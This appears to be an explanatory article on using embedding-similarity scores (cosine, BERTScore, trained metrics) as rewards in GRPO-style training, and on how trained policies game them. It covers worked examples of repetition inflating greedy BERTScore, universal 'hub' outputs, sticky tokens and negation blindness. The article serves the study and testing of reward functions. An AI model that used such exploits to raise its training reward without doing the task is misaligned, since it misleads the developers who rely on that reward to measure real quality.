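# Rewards based on embedding similarity, and how trained models game them

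## What a similarity-based reward is and how a model is trained on it

A similarity-based reward is a score that developers use to train a language model on tasks where many wordings would be right, such as explaining an exam answer, translating a sentence or summarizing an article. A second model, the encoder, turns the language model's output into a list of numbers and does the same with a text that the developers accept as good. The closer the two lists are, the higher the reward. The method needs good texts to compare with, but nobody has to rate what the language model writes. Its weakness is that an output can score high without being a good answer, and training is rather effective at finding such outputs.

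Suppose a prompt asks about the weather, and the developers have stored "The weather is lovely today." as the right answer. The model gives two replies, "It's so sunny outside!" and "He drove to the stadium." These three sentences and their similarity scores come from *Semantic Textual Similarity*, a documentation page for the encoder library Sentence Transformers. With one small encoder, the first reply has a similarity of 0.6660 to the stored answer and the second 0.1046, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average is 0.3853. The training step adjusts the model's weights to make the first reply more probable, because it scored above the average, and the second less probable, because it scored below.

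### From two texts to a number

The model in training is called the policy, the stored answer is the reference, and the encoder's list of numbers is an embedding, typically hundreds or thousands of entries long. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an output with embedding $u$ and a reference with embedding $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $u\cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\lVert u\rVert$ is the length of $u$. The lengths cancel, so only direction counts: the value is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

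Developers seldom use the raw cosine as it stands. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam and found that almost any two explanations had a high cosine. They therefore subtracted the output's similarity to $\bar v$, an average embedding of random texts from their data, and multiplied by four:

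$$R_{\text{sim}}=4\,[\cos(u,v)-\cos(u,\bar v)].$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward for Tibetan translations and headlines that score below a threshold, set at the level of adequacy the model had already reached. It rescales the scores above the threshold to run from 0 to 1. Plashchinsky's *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) uses a stronger model's answers as references. It sets negative cosines to zero and raises the rest to a power of at least one, which favors very close matches.

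### Sample, score, reinforce

Training repeats one cycle. The policy samples several outputs for a prompt, the reward function scores each of them, and an update raises the probability of the better ones and lowers that of the worse. Most recent work runs this cycle with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a further model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the average of the group instead. If the $G$ outputs for one prompt earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, output $i$ receives the advantage

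$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Every token (word or word piece) in the output receives the same advantage. A positive advantage pushes the probabilities of those tokens up and a negative one pushes them down, with a cap on how much any single update can gain from the change. Pappone and colleagues sampled six outputs per prompt, Zhang and colleagues eight, and *DeepSeekMath* sixty-four.

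In the weather case the standard deviation is 0.2807, so the advantages are exactly +1 and −1. They would be the same if the two scores had been 0.67 and 0.66, because GRPO ignores the level of the rewards and keeps only how they compare within the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group whose outputs all earn the same score therefore contributes nothing to the update, however many of them are wrong. Small differences are a bigger concern for cosine scores, which tend to bunch together. A gap of 0.01, which may reflect only a difference in phrasing, can affect the update as much as a large gap would. Some developers avoid dividing by the standard deviation for reasons like this; Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, use a variant that only subtracts the mean.

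Under this formula, multiplying every reward in a group by four changes no advantage, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. The multiplier used by Pappone and colleagues matters only because they add three other rewards to the similarity score: for the correct final answer, the required tags and a non-empty block of reasoning. A larger multiplier gives similarity more weight against those three. Subtracting the similarity to $\bar v$ can change advantages even without other rewards, because that term varies from output to output. It lowers the reward for text that resembles explanations in general.

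One more term holds the policy near its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the model from which training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. (Papers often call $\pi_0$ the "reference model", which has nothing to do with the reference text.) GRPO places this penalty directly in the loss and leaves the reward untouched.

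*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring and deters it from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. The second reason also applies to encoders, which are trained on ordinary text too and may give odd values for unusual strings. But a large enough gain in reward will outweigh the penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ varies widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and Pappone and colleagues 0.05, while Plashchinsky started from 0.00005 and penalized the distance between successive versions of the policy. That slows each step, but many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started.

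### Gaming, as opposed to error

Gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when the policy's reward rises while the quality it should measure stays flat or falls. This is more specific than scoring errors, which occur with any reward. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to game the reward, since training favors high-scoring outputs whether or not they are good.

If an encoder badly overrates one output in a hundred, the error does little harm when evaluating a finished system, because it shifts the average score only slightly. In training, however, an overrated output scores highest in its group, receives a positive advantage and becomes more probable in the next round of sampling. After enough rounds, such outputs can make up most of what the policy writes. A score's average accuracy on existing texts is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work as a reward, since training will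 produce new texts that were not included when the accuracy was measured.

The clearest demonstration used a preference model, a reward model that developers fit to human choices between outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization policies against one such model, optimizing some more strongly than others, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Stronger optimization made them worse even as their predicted quality kept rising, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The same thing happened when they optimized ROUGE, a word-overlap score. Motwani and colleagues report a similar result for a language model that scores stories against a fixed checklist. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, while the win rate against the untrained model showed no consistent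 gain.

None of those scores is a cosine, but the mechanism does not depend on the kind of score. Zhang and colleagues' multilingual encoder can place a mixed-language sentence close to a purely Tibetan reference. They expected this to cause trouble, so they added a rule that withholds part of the reward from mixed-script output. Plashchinsky calls embedding similarity "only a proxy" and warns that generic or templated answers may score well. One training run in that paper looks like an example of this. The policy had to turn a cheerful sentence into a gloomy one, and its reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there while the variety of its outputs collapsed. The paper has no human evaluation, so it is hard to say how bad the rewrites were.

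### Why developers use these rewards

The older alternative is to count shared words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, combines the proportions $p_n$ of the output's runs of one, two, three and four words that also occur in the reference:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n\log p_n\Big),$$

with weights $w_n$ and a factor BP that lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE, from summarization, comes in several versions; ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. On the weather example ROUGE-L goes badly wrong. "It's so sunny outside!" has no word in common with the reference and scores 0. "He drove to the stadium." shares the word "the" and scores 0.2. A policy training on ROUGE-L would learn to talk about the stadium.

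Word-overlap scores are less reliable on five-word sentences than on longer texts, which have more words to compare. Embedding similarity may also depend partly on wording. The same library page gives a score of 0.8939 for "The new movie is awesome" and "The new movie is so great", which share four words, and 0.6660 for the weather paraphrase, which shares none. These two pairs are consistent with an effect of wording but are too few to establish it.

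Checking for an exact answer works in mathematics but fails almost everywhere else. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026), on models that answer questions about audio recordings, gives the example of the reply "The child is in a quiet indoor room". The reply is correct but scores zero because the stored answer is "Quiet indoor room". If all eight sampled replies fail this way, GRPO gets no training signal. The paper's fix was to accept any reply that contains the stored answer, which is reasonable when the stored answer is three words long but useless when it is a paragraph.

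Plashchinsky compared a binary reward with a cosine-similarity reward on five small tasks, such as naming the color that two others make or giving the opposite of an adjective. With the binary reward, which was 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else, the policies' scores stayed near zero through 100,000 attempts per task. With the cosine reward, scores rose, reaching between 0.7 and 0.8 on antonyms. This is good evidence that a graded score gives the policy a signal it can learn from, but weaker evidence that the policy learned the task, because the scores that rose were the similarity scores themselves, and a word and its opposite often have similar embeddings.

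Preference models don't need a reference, but they take a lot of labeling and computation. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' time to collect 64,832 comparisons, on summarization alone. The model must then run on every sampled output. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found BLEU to be up to 48 times faster than a preference model with eight billion parameters. An encoder's speed falls somewhere between the two, because it is a neural network but can be small and needs only one pass over each text. Pappone and colleagues used one with 600 million parameters. Similarity is cheap when an existing dataset or a stronger model supplies the references, but the saving may disappear if experts must write them from scratch.

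### From word overlap to embeddings

The idea of training on a text-similarity score is about ten years old. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces it to a mismatch in the mid-2010s, when developers trained text generators to predict the next word of a human text but judged them by BLEU or ROUGE. Reinforcement learning let them train directly on those scores. They tried it on translation, image captions and summaries, and the policies produced clumsy text that maximized the score. Researchers responded by mixing in ordinary next-word training and adding hand-written rewards.

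Around 2018, researchers began to score meaning instead of wording, and Gehrmann, citing three papers from 2018 and 2019, credits the change with much less gaming. Researchers then typically introduced a new metric, validated it, and later used it as a reward. BLEURT, a metric trained on human quality ratings, appeared in 2020, and other researchers tested it as a reward in 2021. Work on preference models developed almost separately. By Gehrmann's count, citations between the two fields make up less than a tenth of the total. GRPO has since made it easy to use any score as a reward, which helps explain the recent increase in cosine rewards.

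Word-overlap scores are still in use, though. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU, with five model-written references per prompt, agreed with human choices between chatbot answers 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the eight-billion-parameter preference model and 65.1% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) rewards poems and meeting summaries with a blend of two overlap scores. A developer who proposes an embedding reward should therefore have to show that it beats BLEU.

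Four kinds of score are now candidates for the reward, and they differ most in their training data. General-purpose encoders, such as those in Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, learn from pairs of texts that belong together, so they learn to measure relatedness, not quality. Token-matching scores such as BERTScore compare texts token by token, using the embeddings of a pretrained language model. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a trained metric, PrefBERT, and compares it with BERTScore and a preference model, GRM-LLaMA-3B. Only PrefBERT and GRM-LLaMA-3B learned from judgments of which answers are good.

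| Kind of score | Input | Data behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text cosine | One embedding for the output, one for the reference | Pairs of related texts: more than a billion for the general-purpose encoders of Sentence Transformers, Chinese–Tibetan translations for the encoder of Zhang and colleagues |
| Token matching (BERTScore) | An embedding for every token of the output and of the reference | Ordinary text, from the pretraining of the underlying language model; no quality ratings |
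| Trained metric (PrefBERT) | Output and reference together, as one string | About 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5, in the work of Li and colleagues |
| Preference model (GRM-LLaMA-3B) | Prompt and output, without a reference | About 80,000 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected answer |

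## Choosing the similarity score: whole texts or matched tokens

Whole-text cosine and token matching both start with an encoder that produces a vector for every token in a text. A whole-text score merges each text's vectors into one embedding, then compares the two embeddings. A token-matching score compares individual tokens across the two texts, then averages the results. Merging first tends to hide small changes in a long text. Token matching keeps more detail, but in its usual form it lets a policy raise its reward by repeating itself.

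### One embedding for a whole text

Developers call the merging step pooling. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) tried three versions: keeping only the vector of a special marker token, taking the largest value in each position, and taking the average. It made the average the default, and *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lists the widely used encoders SimCSE and E5 as doing the same. For token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, this mean pooling gives

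$$\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j .$$

Averaging token vectors ignores their order. *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) points out that with fixed word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, shuffling a sentence doesn't change its embedding. Modern encoders avoid this extreme because each token's vector also depends on the words around it, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get different embeddings, though the difference may be small.

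Averaging also dilutes detail. If one token in a hundred changes and the others keep their vectors, the embedding moves by only a hundredth of the distance between the old token vector and the new one. In practice, the other vectors also shift somewhat because they depend on context. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars with a copy that differs only by the words "very well". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. This is only one pair, but if the other sentence were the reference answer, the negated version would receive a higher reward than the version without the negation.

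*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits a software check that uses cosine similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" had a cosine of 0.9608. The 56 changes that broke the meaning scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, while 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no cutoff could have separated them. The check did worst when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed.

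Frias's explanation is that cosine mostly tracks wording. Reversing an instruction usually takes one changed word, whereas a good paraphrase changes nearly all of them. In the audit's test texts, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full paraphrases shared about 6%. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, the two strongest encoders scored the paraphrase higher roughly 79 to 90% of the time. So those embeddings carry information about the reversal, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. The test sets had only ten pairs per condition, and the encoder in the audited check did no better than chance even at equal overlap.

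In training, the policy writes without seeing the reference, so it can't copy the wording and flip a verb. The score can still fail when the policy's samples resemble one another. Eight explanations of a prescription may say the same thing except for the dose, and then their cosine similarities to the reference will be almost equal. GRPO would then amplify the small differences that remain, which may have nothing to do with the dose.

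Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* that using a single vector limits how far a better encoder could solve this problem. An encoder that must place a sentence close to others on the same topic tends to produce an embedding that is roughly the sum of the sentence's parts, and that sum is the same whatever order the parts are in. They adapt this from a proof about encoders for images and captions, but their argument for text is informal.

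They also tested this by training four encoders to push apart pairs of sentences that differed by a negation, a swapped role or a reversed spatial relation. Cosine similarity fell for negations and spatial relations, but the improvement was less clear for swapped roles. The training also made document search on unfamiliar data worse, by 8 to 9% for the three small encoders and 40% for the larger one. Each run took only about four minutes, so longer training might find a better balance. Some of the loss in search might not matter for a reward function, which doesn't search a document collection. But a reward function does need to score a loosely worded answer as close to the reference, which requires much the same ability.

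Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, offer a partial defense of averaging. They looked for pairs of texts whose token vectors have similar averages but are spread out differently, because there the average hides a real difference. Their measure is

$$(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma ,$$

where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the two averages and $d_\Sigma$ the distance between the two spreads, both scaled from 0 to 1. Over pairs of Wikipedia texts, the pretrained model BERT averaged 0.396. GTE-base, an encoder made by training BERT further on related texts, averaged 0.018. Most of the other encoders also improved on the models they came from, although one popular small encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, got worse.

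The improvement occurs because the token vectors within a text are similar, so averaging them discards little. But the test pairs were random Wikipedia texts, mostly on unrelated subjects, which are much easier to tell apart than a sentence and its negation. If all the token vectors in a text are nearly the same, any missing detail was lost before pooling, and comparing the vectors one by one cannot recover it. Token matching therefore needs an encoder that keeps the token vectors within a text distinct.

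### Comparing token by token

BERTScore, the best-known token-matching score, takes its vectors from a middle layer of an ordinary pretrained language model. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, recommend layer 17 of the 24 in RoBERTa-large for English. Let the output have token vectors $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_m$ and the reference $y_1,\dots,y_k$, all scaled to length 1 so that a product of two vectors is their cosine. Then

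$$P=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\ \hat y_i\cdot y_j,\qquad
R=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{i}\ \hat y_i\cdot y_j,\qquad
F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the average similarity between each output token and its best match in the reference. Recall, $R$, is the average similarity between each reference token and its best match in the output. An optional weighting makes rare tokens count for more.

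Neither precision nor recall is a safe reward by itself. Ignoring how context changes a token's embedding, a single word from the reference has perfect precision, and adding words to an output can never lower its recall. On a set of shortened sentences, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found that recall correlated better with human ratings of meaning (0.64, against 0.36 for precision), while precision correlated better with ratings of grammar (0.47, against 0.29 for recall). They recommend $F_1$ for general use. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses it, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, as a training reward for open-ended answers.

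Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, much as cosine similarities do. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, the average score of a million random sentence pairs, and divide by $1-b$. This rescaling lowered one English–German translation system's score from 0.867 to 0.656. It makes scores easier to read, but it doesn't change GRPO's advantages when BERTScore is the only reward.

Token matching handles synonyms well. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", whereas BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign". Token matching is less good at detecting factual errors. Among 560 translations, BERTScore ranked one that had changed "German" to "English" 131st, while human raters ranked it 558th. Names of languages occur in similar sentences, so their vectors are probably close.

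The formulas don't include token positions, so any sensitivity to word order has to come from the context already present in the vectors. That sensitivity is modest. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues tested this with pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", mixed with real paraphrases. BERTScore gave the real paraphrase the higher score about 69% of the time. BLEU did so 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. A classifier trained on such pairs reached 83%.

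Ralev and colleagues got a worse result from MaxSim, a retrieval score with the same formula as BERTScore's precision. It rated sentences as almost identical across nearly 6,000 pairs that differed by a negation, a swapped role or a reversed spatial relation. A small neural network trained for this task did much better using the whole grid of token similarities, including the position of each match, so the token vectors held useful information that the best-match average discarded.

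### How repetition raises the score

BERTScore uses greedy matching, which pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired with others. BLEU, by contrast, counts each word of the reference at most once.

Suppose the reference is A B C and the output is A B X. Ignore context, so that a token has the same vector wherever it appears. A and B match exactly, X matches C at 0.3, and every other pair of different tokens has similarity 0. Then

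$$P=R=\frac{1+1+0.3}{3}=0.767,\qquad F_1=0.767.$$

Now the policy appends three more copies of A, giving A B X A A A. Each copy matches the single A in the reference perfectly:

$$P=\frac{1+1+0.3+1+1+1}{6}=\frac{5.3}{6}=0.883,\qquad R=\frac{1+1+0.3}{3}=0.767,$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.883\times0.767}{0.883+0.767}=0.821.$$

The output is plainly worse, but its score is higher. All of the gain comes from precision, since the reference tokens already had their best matches. More copies would raise precision toward 1 and $F_1$ toward a limit of 0.868, because recall stays at 0.767. If the embeddings depended on context, a copy of A in a string of As would match less than perfectly, but repetition would still raise precision whenever the added token matched better than the output's current average.

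One-to-one matching removes this gain. It allows each token at most one partner and picks the pairs with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A with A, B with B and X with C. The three extra copies get no partner and add nothing to the total, but they still count toward the length of the output:

$$P=\frac{1+1+0.3}{6}=0.383,\qquad R=\frac{1+1+0.3}{3}=0.767,$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.383\times0.767}{0.383+0.767}=0.511.$$

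Without the copies, one-to-one matching also gives 0.767, so the repetition now costs a third of the score.

Earth mover's matching is a softer version. It treats each text as a quantity of mass spread over its tokens and finds the cheapest way to move the output's mass onto the reference, where moving between similar tokens costs little. A token may divide its mass among several partners. With equal shares, each of the six output tokens holds 1/6 and each of the three reference tokens has room for 1/3. The four As hold 4/6 between them, but the A in the reference has room for only half of that. The rest has to go to B and C, where its similarity is 0. Precision and recall come out equal:

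$$P=R=F_1=\frac13\times1+\frac16\times1+\frac16\times0.3=0.55.$$

Under either alternative, a policy can still gain by leaving things out. If it drops X and writes only A B, precision is 1 and recall is 0.667, so $F_1$ rises from 0.767 to 0.8 under both one-to-one and greedy matching. In general, one-to-one $F_1$ rises when the policy deletes a token whose match is worth less than half the current score. Dropping X may be harmless if X was a mistake, but the score also rises if X was a correct point in unusual words.

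### The matching rules as training rewards

Jin and Gildea (2022), in *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments for AMR-to-Text Generation*, compared all three rules as rewards. An AMR, or Abstract Meaning Representation, is a graph of a sentence's meaning, and the task is to write the sentence from the graph. They trained a small version of the language model T5, with 60 million parameters, on about 36,000 pairs of graphs and sentences. Their loss was

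$$L=0.3\,L_{\text{RL}}+0.7\,L_{\text{CE}},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is ordinary next-word training on the reference. The reinforcement learning term, $L_{\text{RL}}$, compares the reward of a sampled sentence with that of the sentence the model writes when it always picks the most probable next token. A sample that beats this baseline becomes more probable.

| Reward | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
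| None (next-word training only) | 36.37 | 56.30 |
| BLEU | 37.06 | 56.08 |
| Greedy matching | 36.06 | 55.45 |
| Earth mover's matching | 36.91 | 55.96 |
| One-to-one matching | 37.65 | 57.01 |

One-to-one matching scored highest on both BLEU and BLEURT, and on BLEU it beat the policy trained on BLEU. Greedy matching scored lowest on both, below the model trained without reinforcement learning. BLEU might favor one-to-one matching because it also limits how often a reference word counts, but BLEURT has no such limit and the same methods came first and last on it. The results have no error bars, and the 0.31-point BLEU gap between greedy matching and no reinforcement learning could be noise. The 1.59-point gap between greedy and one-to-one matching is less likely to be noise. No human raters compared the outputs.

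The paper's example of repetition is a sentence about defrosting bacteria. The reference, the one-to-one policy's output and the output of the model without a reward each mention the bacteria twice. The greedy policy's output mentions them three times and ends with the claim that the bacterium was not known "to die of all the bacteriums". Jin and Gildea say only that greedy matching may cause the repetition. One extra mention in one sentence is weak evidence, and they don't report how often each policy repeated itself.

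The greedy reward also differed from standard BERTScore. Jin and Gildea used T5's own lowest-level token embeddings, to avoid relying on an outside encoder trained on a different kind of text. At that level, a token presumably has the same vector in every sentence. If so, the example with A, B and C closely describes their reward, and none of their three matching rewards could detect word order, so the model had to learn it from the next-word part of the loss. Standard BERTScore may encourage repetition less because its vectors depend on context.

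Greedy matching works well for judging finished translations. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues compared it with earth mover's matching on translations into English from seven languages and found no consistent advantage for either. For German, the correlation with human ratings was 0.680 for greedy matching and 0.655 for the basic earth mover's version. But none of those translations came from a policy trained on BERTScore, so few of them would have contained the repetition that greedy matching scores too highly.

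BERTScore can fail as a reward even when highly repetitive outputs are excluded from the preferred examples. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to reconstruct a short text from the internal activations that the text produces in an unchanged copy of the same model. They sampled eight reconstructions per text and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest BERTScore to the one with the lowest, never using a highly repetitive reconstruction as the preferred one. BERTScore barely changed, from 0.424 to 0.423. A larger language model's ratings of how well the reconstructions conveyed the text also fell slightly, from 0.254 to 0.247 for gist and from 0.335 to 0.332 for details.

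When they chose the pairs by gist rating instead, gist rose to 0.363 and detail to 0.422, while BERTScore dropped to 0.348. The larger model's ratings were used both to choose the pairs and to grade the results, so some of that gain may reflect its own preferences. That doesn't explain why training on BERTScore failed to raise even BERTScore. The model seems to have learned very little from those pairs, rather than learning to game the reward, since the reward never rose.

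### Letting a model learn the comparison

A trained metric replaces the fixed formula with one fitted to human ratings. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, feed the reference and the output into BERT together, so that the vectors for each text depend on the other text as well. BERT condenses the pair into one vector $v$, and a final linear layer, the regression head, turns it into a predicted rating:

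$$\hat r=Wv+b .$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and BERT's weights to minimize the squared difference between $\hat r$ and the human rating. PrefBERT, the metric from Li and colleagues, also takes the two texts together as input.

BLEURT learns to predict human ratings instead of computing a cosine or following a matching rule. It can learn to give low scores to answers with a missing "not" if raters do so and its training data contain enough such answers. Human ratings are scarce, so Sellam and colleagues first trained it on 6.5 million artificial pairs. They made these from Wikipedia sentences by replacing or deleting words, or by translating the sentence into another language and back. On translations from 2017, BLEURT's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.625, compared with 0.580 for BERTScore and 0.324 for BLEU.

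COMET, a trained metric for translation, has a different design. It encodes the source sentence, the output and the reference separately and pools each into one embedding: $s$, $h$ and $r$. According to *COMET* (2020), a small neural network then predicts the rating from

$$[\,h;\ r;\ h\odot s;\ h\odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|\,],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. For embeddings of length 1, cosine similarity is the plain sum of the entries of $h\odot r$. COMET can learn to give some of those entries more weight than others, but it cannot use a detail that pooling has already removed. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) keeps this design and trains it on ratings for Indian languages. A developer who wants a trained metric to catch small contradictions should therefore check whether it reads the two texts together.

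A score fitted to human ratings can also be less reliable on texts unlike those people rated. Sellam and colleagues acknowledge that scores with fixed matching rules, such as BERTScore, can be more robust when new texts differ from the training data. A policy produces new kinds of text throughout training. Their learned score, BLEURT, later failed badly when researchers used it as a reward for translation.

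## Testing a score before training on it

Developers can find many of a score's faults before training on it by writing deliberately bad texts for a few hundred references and scoring them. Each bad text needs a good one for comparison, ideally a correct answer worded differently from the reference, because that is what a successful policy would write.

| Text to score against the reference | What a high score would mean |
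|---|---|
| Fluent text on an unrelated subject | The score has a high floor, so a value like 0.7 may mean nothing |
| The reference with its main claim negated | A wrong answer can earn as much as a right one |
| The reference with a number or name changed | Factual errors cost little |
| The reference, or one sentence of it, repeated | Padding costs nothing |
| The prompt, copied back | The policy can earn reward without answering |
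| One fixed text, scored against every reference | The policy can earn reward without reading the prompt |

GRPO uses only the relative scores within a group, so the gap between the good text's score and the bad text's score matters more than either score alone. If a wrong number lowers the score by 0.02 and a change of phrasing lowers it by 0.05, the policy will learn to match phrasing more than to get numbers right.

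### How well unrelated text scores

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, studied how an outsider could plant text that an embedding-based search engine ranks highly. As a baseline, they measured the cosine similarity between about fifty search queries and unrelated toxic statements. They measured it again after adding copies of the query to the statement, and again after adding text they had optimized to match the query.

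| Encoder | Unrelated statement | With copies of the query | With optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 0.881 | 0.971 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 0.785 | 0.957 |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 0.618 | 0.974 |
| aMPNet | 0.001 | 0.601 | 0.955 |

Two unrelated texts have a cosine similarity of 0.69 under E5, but the same score from MiniLM would indicate a strong match. A threshold tuned on one encoder therefore won't work on another.

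A high floor means that the embeddings cluster around a common direction, which researchers call anisotropy. Suppose every embedding has length 1, and let $m$ be the average embedding of a large set of texts. For two texts drawn independently from the set, with embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}[u\cdot v]=\mathbb{E}[u]\cdot\mathbb{E}[v]=\lVert m\rVert^2 .$$

If the embeddings point every which way, they cancel out, $m$ is close to zero and so is the average cosine. If they cluster, $m$ is long. Now take a text whose embedding points exactly along $m$. Its average cosine with the others is

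$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert}\cdot v\Big]=\lVert m\rVert ,$$

which is larger than $\lVert m\rVert^2$ whenever $m$ is shorter than 1. With a floor of 0.685, as for E5, such a text would average 0.83 against everything. With MiniLM's floor of 0.016 it would average only 0.13.

Text whose embedding points close to $m$ will be moderately similar to everything, though there may be no readable text that matches $m$ exactly. Researchers call a vector with unusually many near neighbors a hub. These figures understate the risk in training, because the references for one task resemble one another more than random texts do. For example, the average embedding of a thousand explanations of medical exam answers is a longer vector than the average for a thousand random web pages.

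Developers should therefore compute $m$ from their own references. They can also score stock texts, such as a refusal, a bland introduction and each reference in turn, against all the references. If one of these texts has an average score close to that of the policy's real answers, the policy can easily find a universal output, and policies trained for translation have done so. The term that Pappone and colleagues subtract penalizes this kind of text.

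Single tokens can also distort the score. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of Wikipedia sentences and repeatedly inserted the Romanian word "lucrarea" into one sentence of each pair. The encoder Sentence-T5-base then gave the pairs a cosine similarity near 0.8, whatever the sentences were about. That value is the average similarity between the encoder's token embeddings. Inserting "and" the same way had much less effect.

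They call such tokens sticky and found 868 of them in 40 encoders. About 7% are control markers, such as the token that ends a text, and 22% contain characters outside the English alphabet. Others are ordinary words, such as "carpet" in one version of E5.

Sticky tokens harm some encoders more than others. On one search benchmark, they cut Sentence-T5-base's score from 28.6 to 13.7, whereas random tokens left it at 28.5. The larger encoder UAE-Large-V1 did not lose any performance on the same benchmark. Because sticky tokens pull cosine similarities toward an average, they raise low scores and lower high ones. A policy would gain from them only while its answers scored below that average, so they are a problem on hard prompts and early in a run.

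Chen and colleagues suspect that anisotropy causes the effect, but they found anisotropy in all 40 encoders, so they had no encoder without it to compare with. They also used token embeddings as a stand-in for whole texts, and the two can evidently differ. One of the 40 encoders was a version of MiniLM, which gives unrelated texts a cosine near zero in the table above. The difference is another reason to measure the floor on real outputs and references.

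### Negation, numbers and names

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares nine encoders on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated its similarity to a paraphrase, which said a polar bear study may boost the fight against obesity, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The encoder bge-base gave the sentence a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the paraphrase and 0.96 with a plain negation. Seven of the other eight encoders also scored the negation as closer, and the eighth scored the two equally.

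The results were less extreme over a whole benchmark of rated pairs. The paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77% of the time when people had rated the paraphrase between 0.8 and 1, and 48% of the time when they had rated it between 0.6 and 0.8. The rating scale partly explains this. It assigns 0.6 to texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, so an encoder that treats a negation as roughly equivalent is roughly following the scale.

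But Cao's comparison mixes meaning with wording, the same problem Frias found in the software check. To measure how far this can mislead a test, Frias also calculated the chance that a faithful rewrite scores higher than a reversal, where 0.5 is guessing. When the reversals kept nearly all the original words and the rewrites used new ones, that chance was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder setup and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. When wording was held equal, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815 for the same setups, which separates the useful encoders from the useless ones.

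A fair test therefore needs four texts for each reference: two with the same meaning and two with the opposite meaning, with one of each pair in similar words and the other in different words. For a reward, the most informative comparison is between a correct answer in new words and the same answer with a "not" added, because a group of samples from one policy often contains such pairs.

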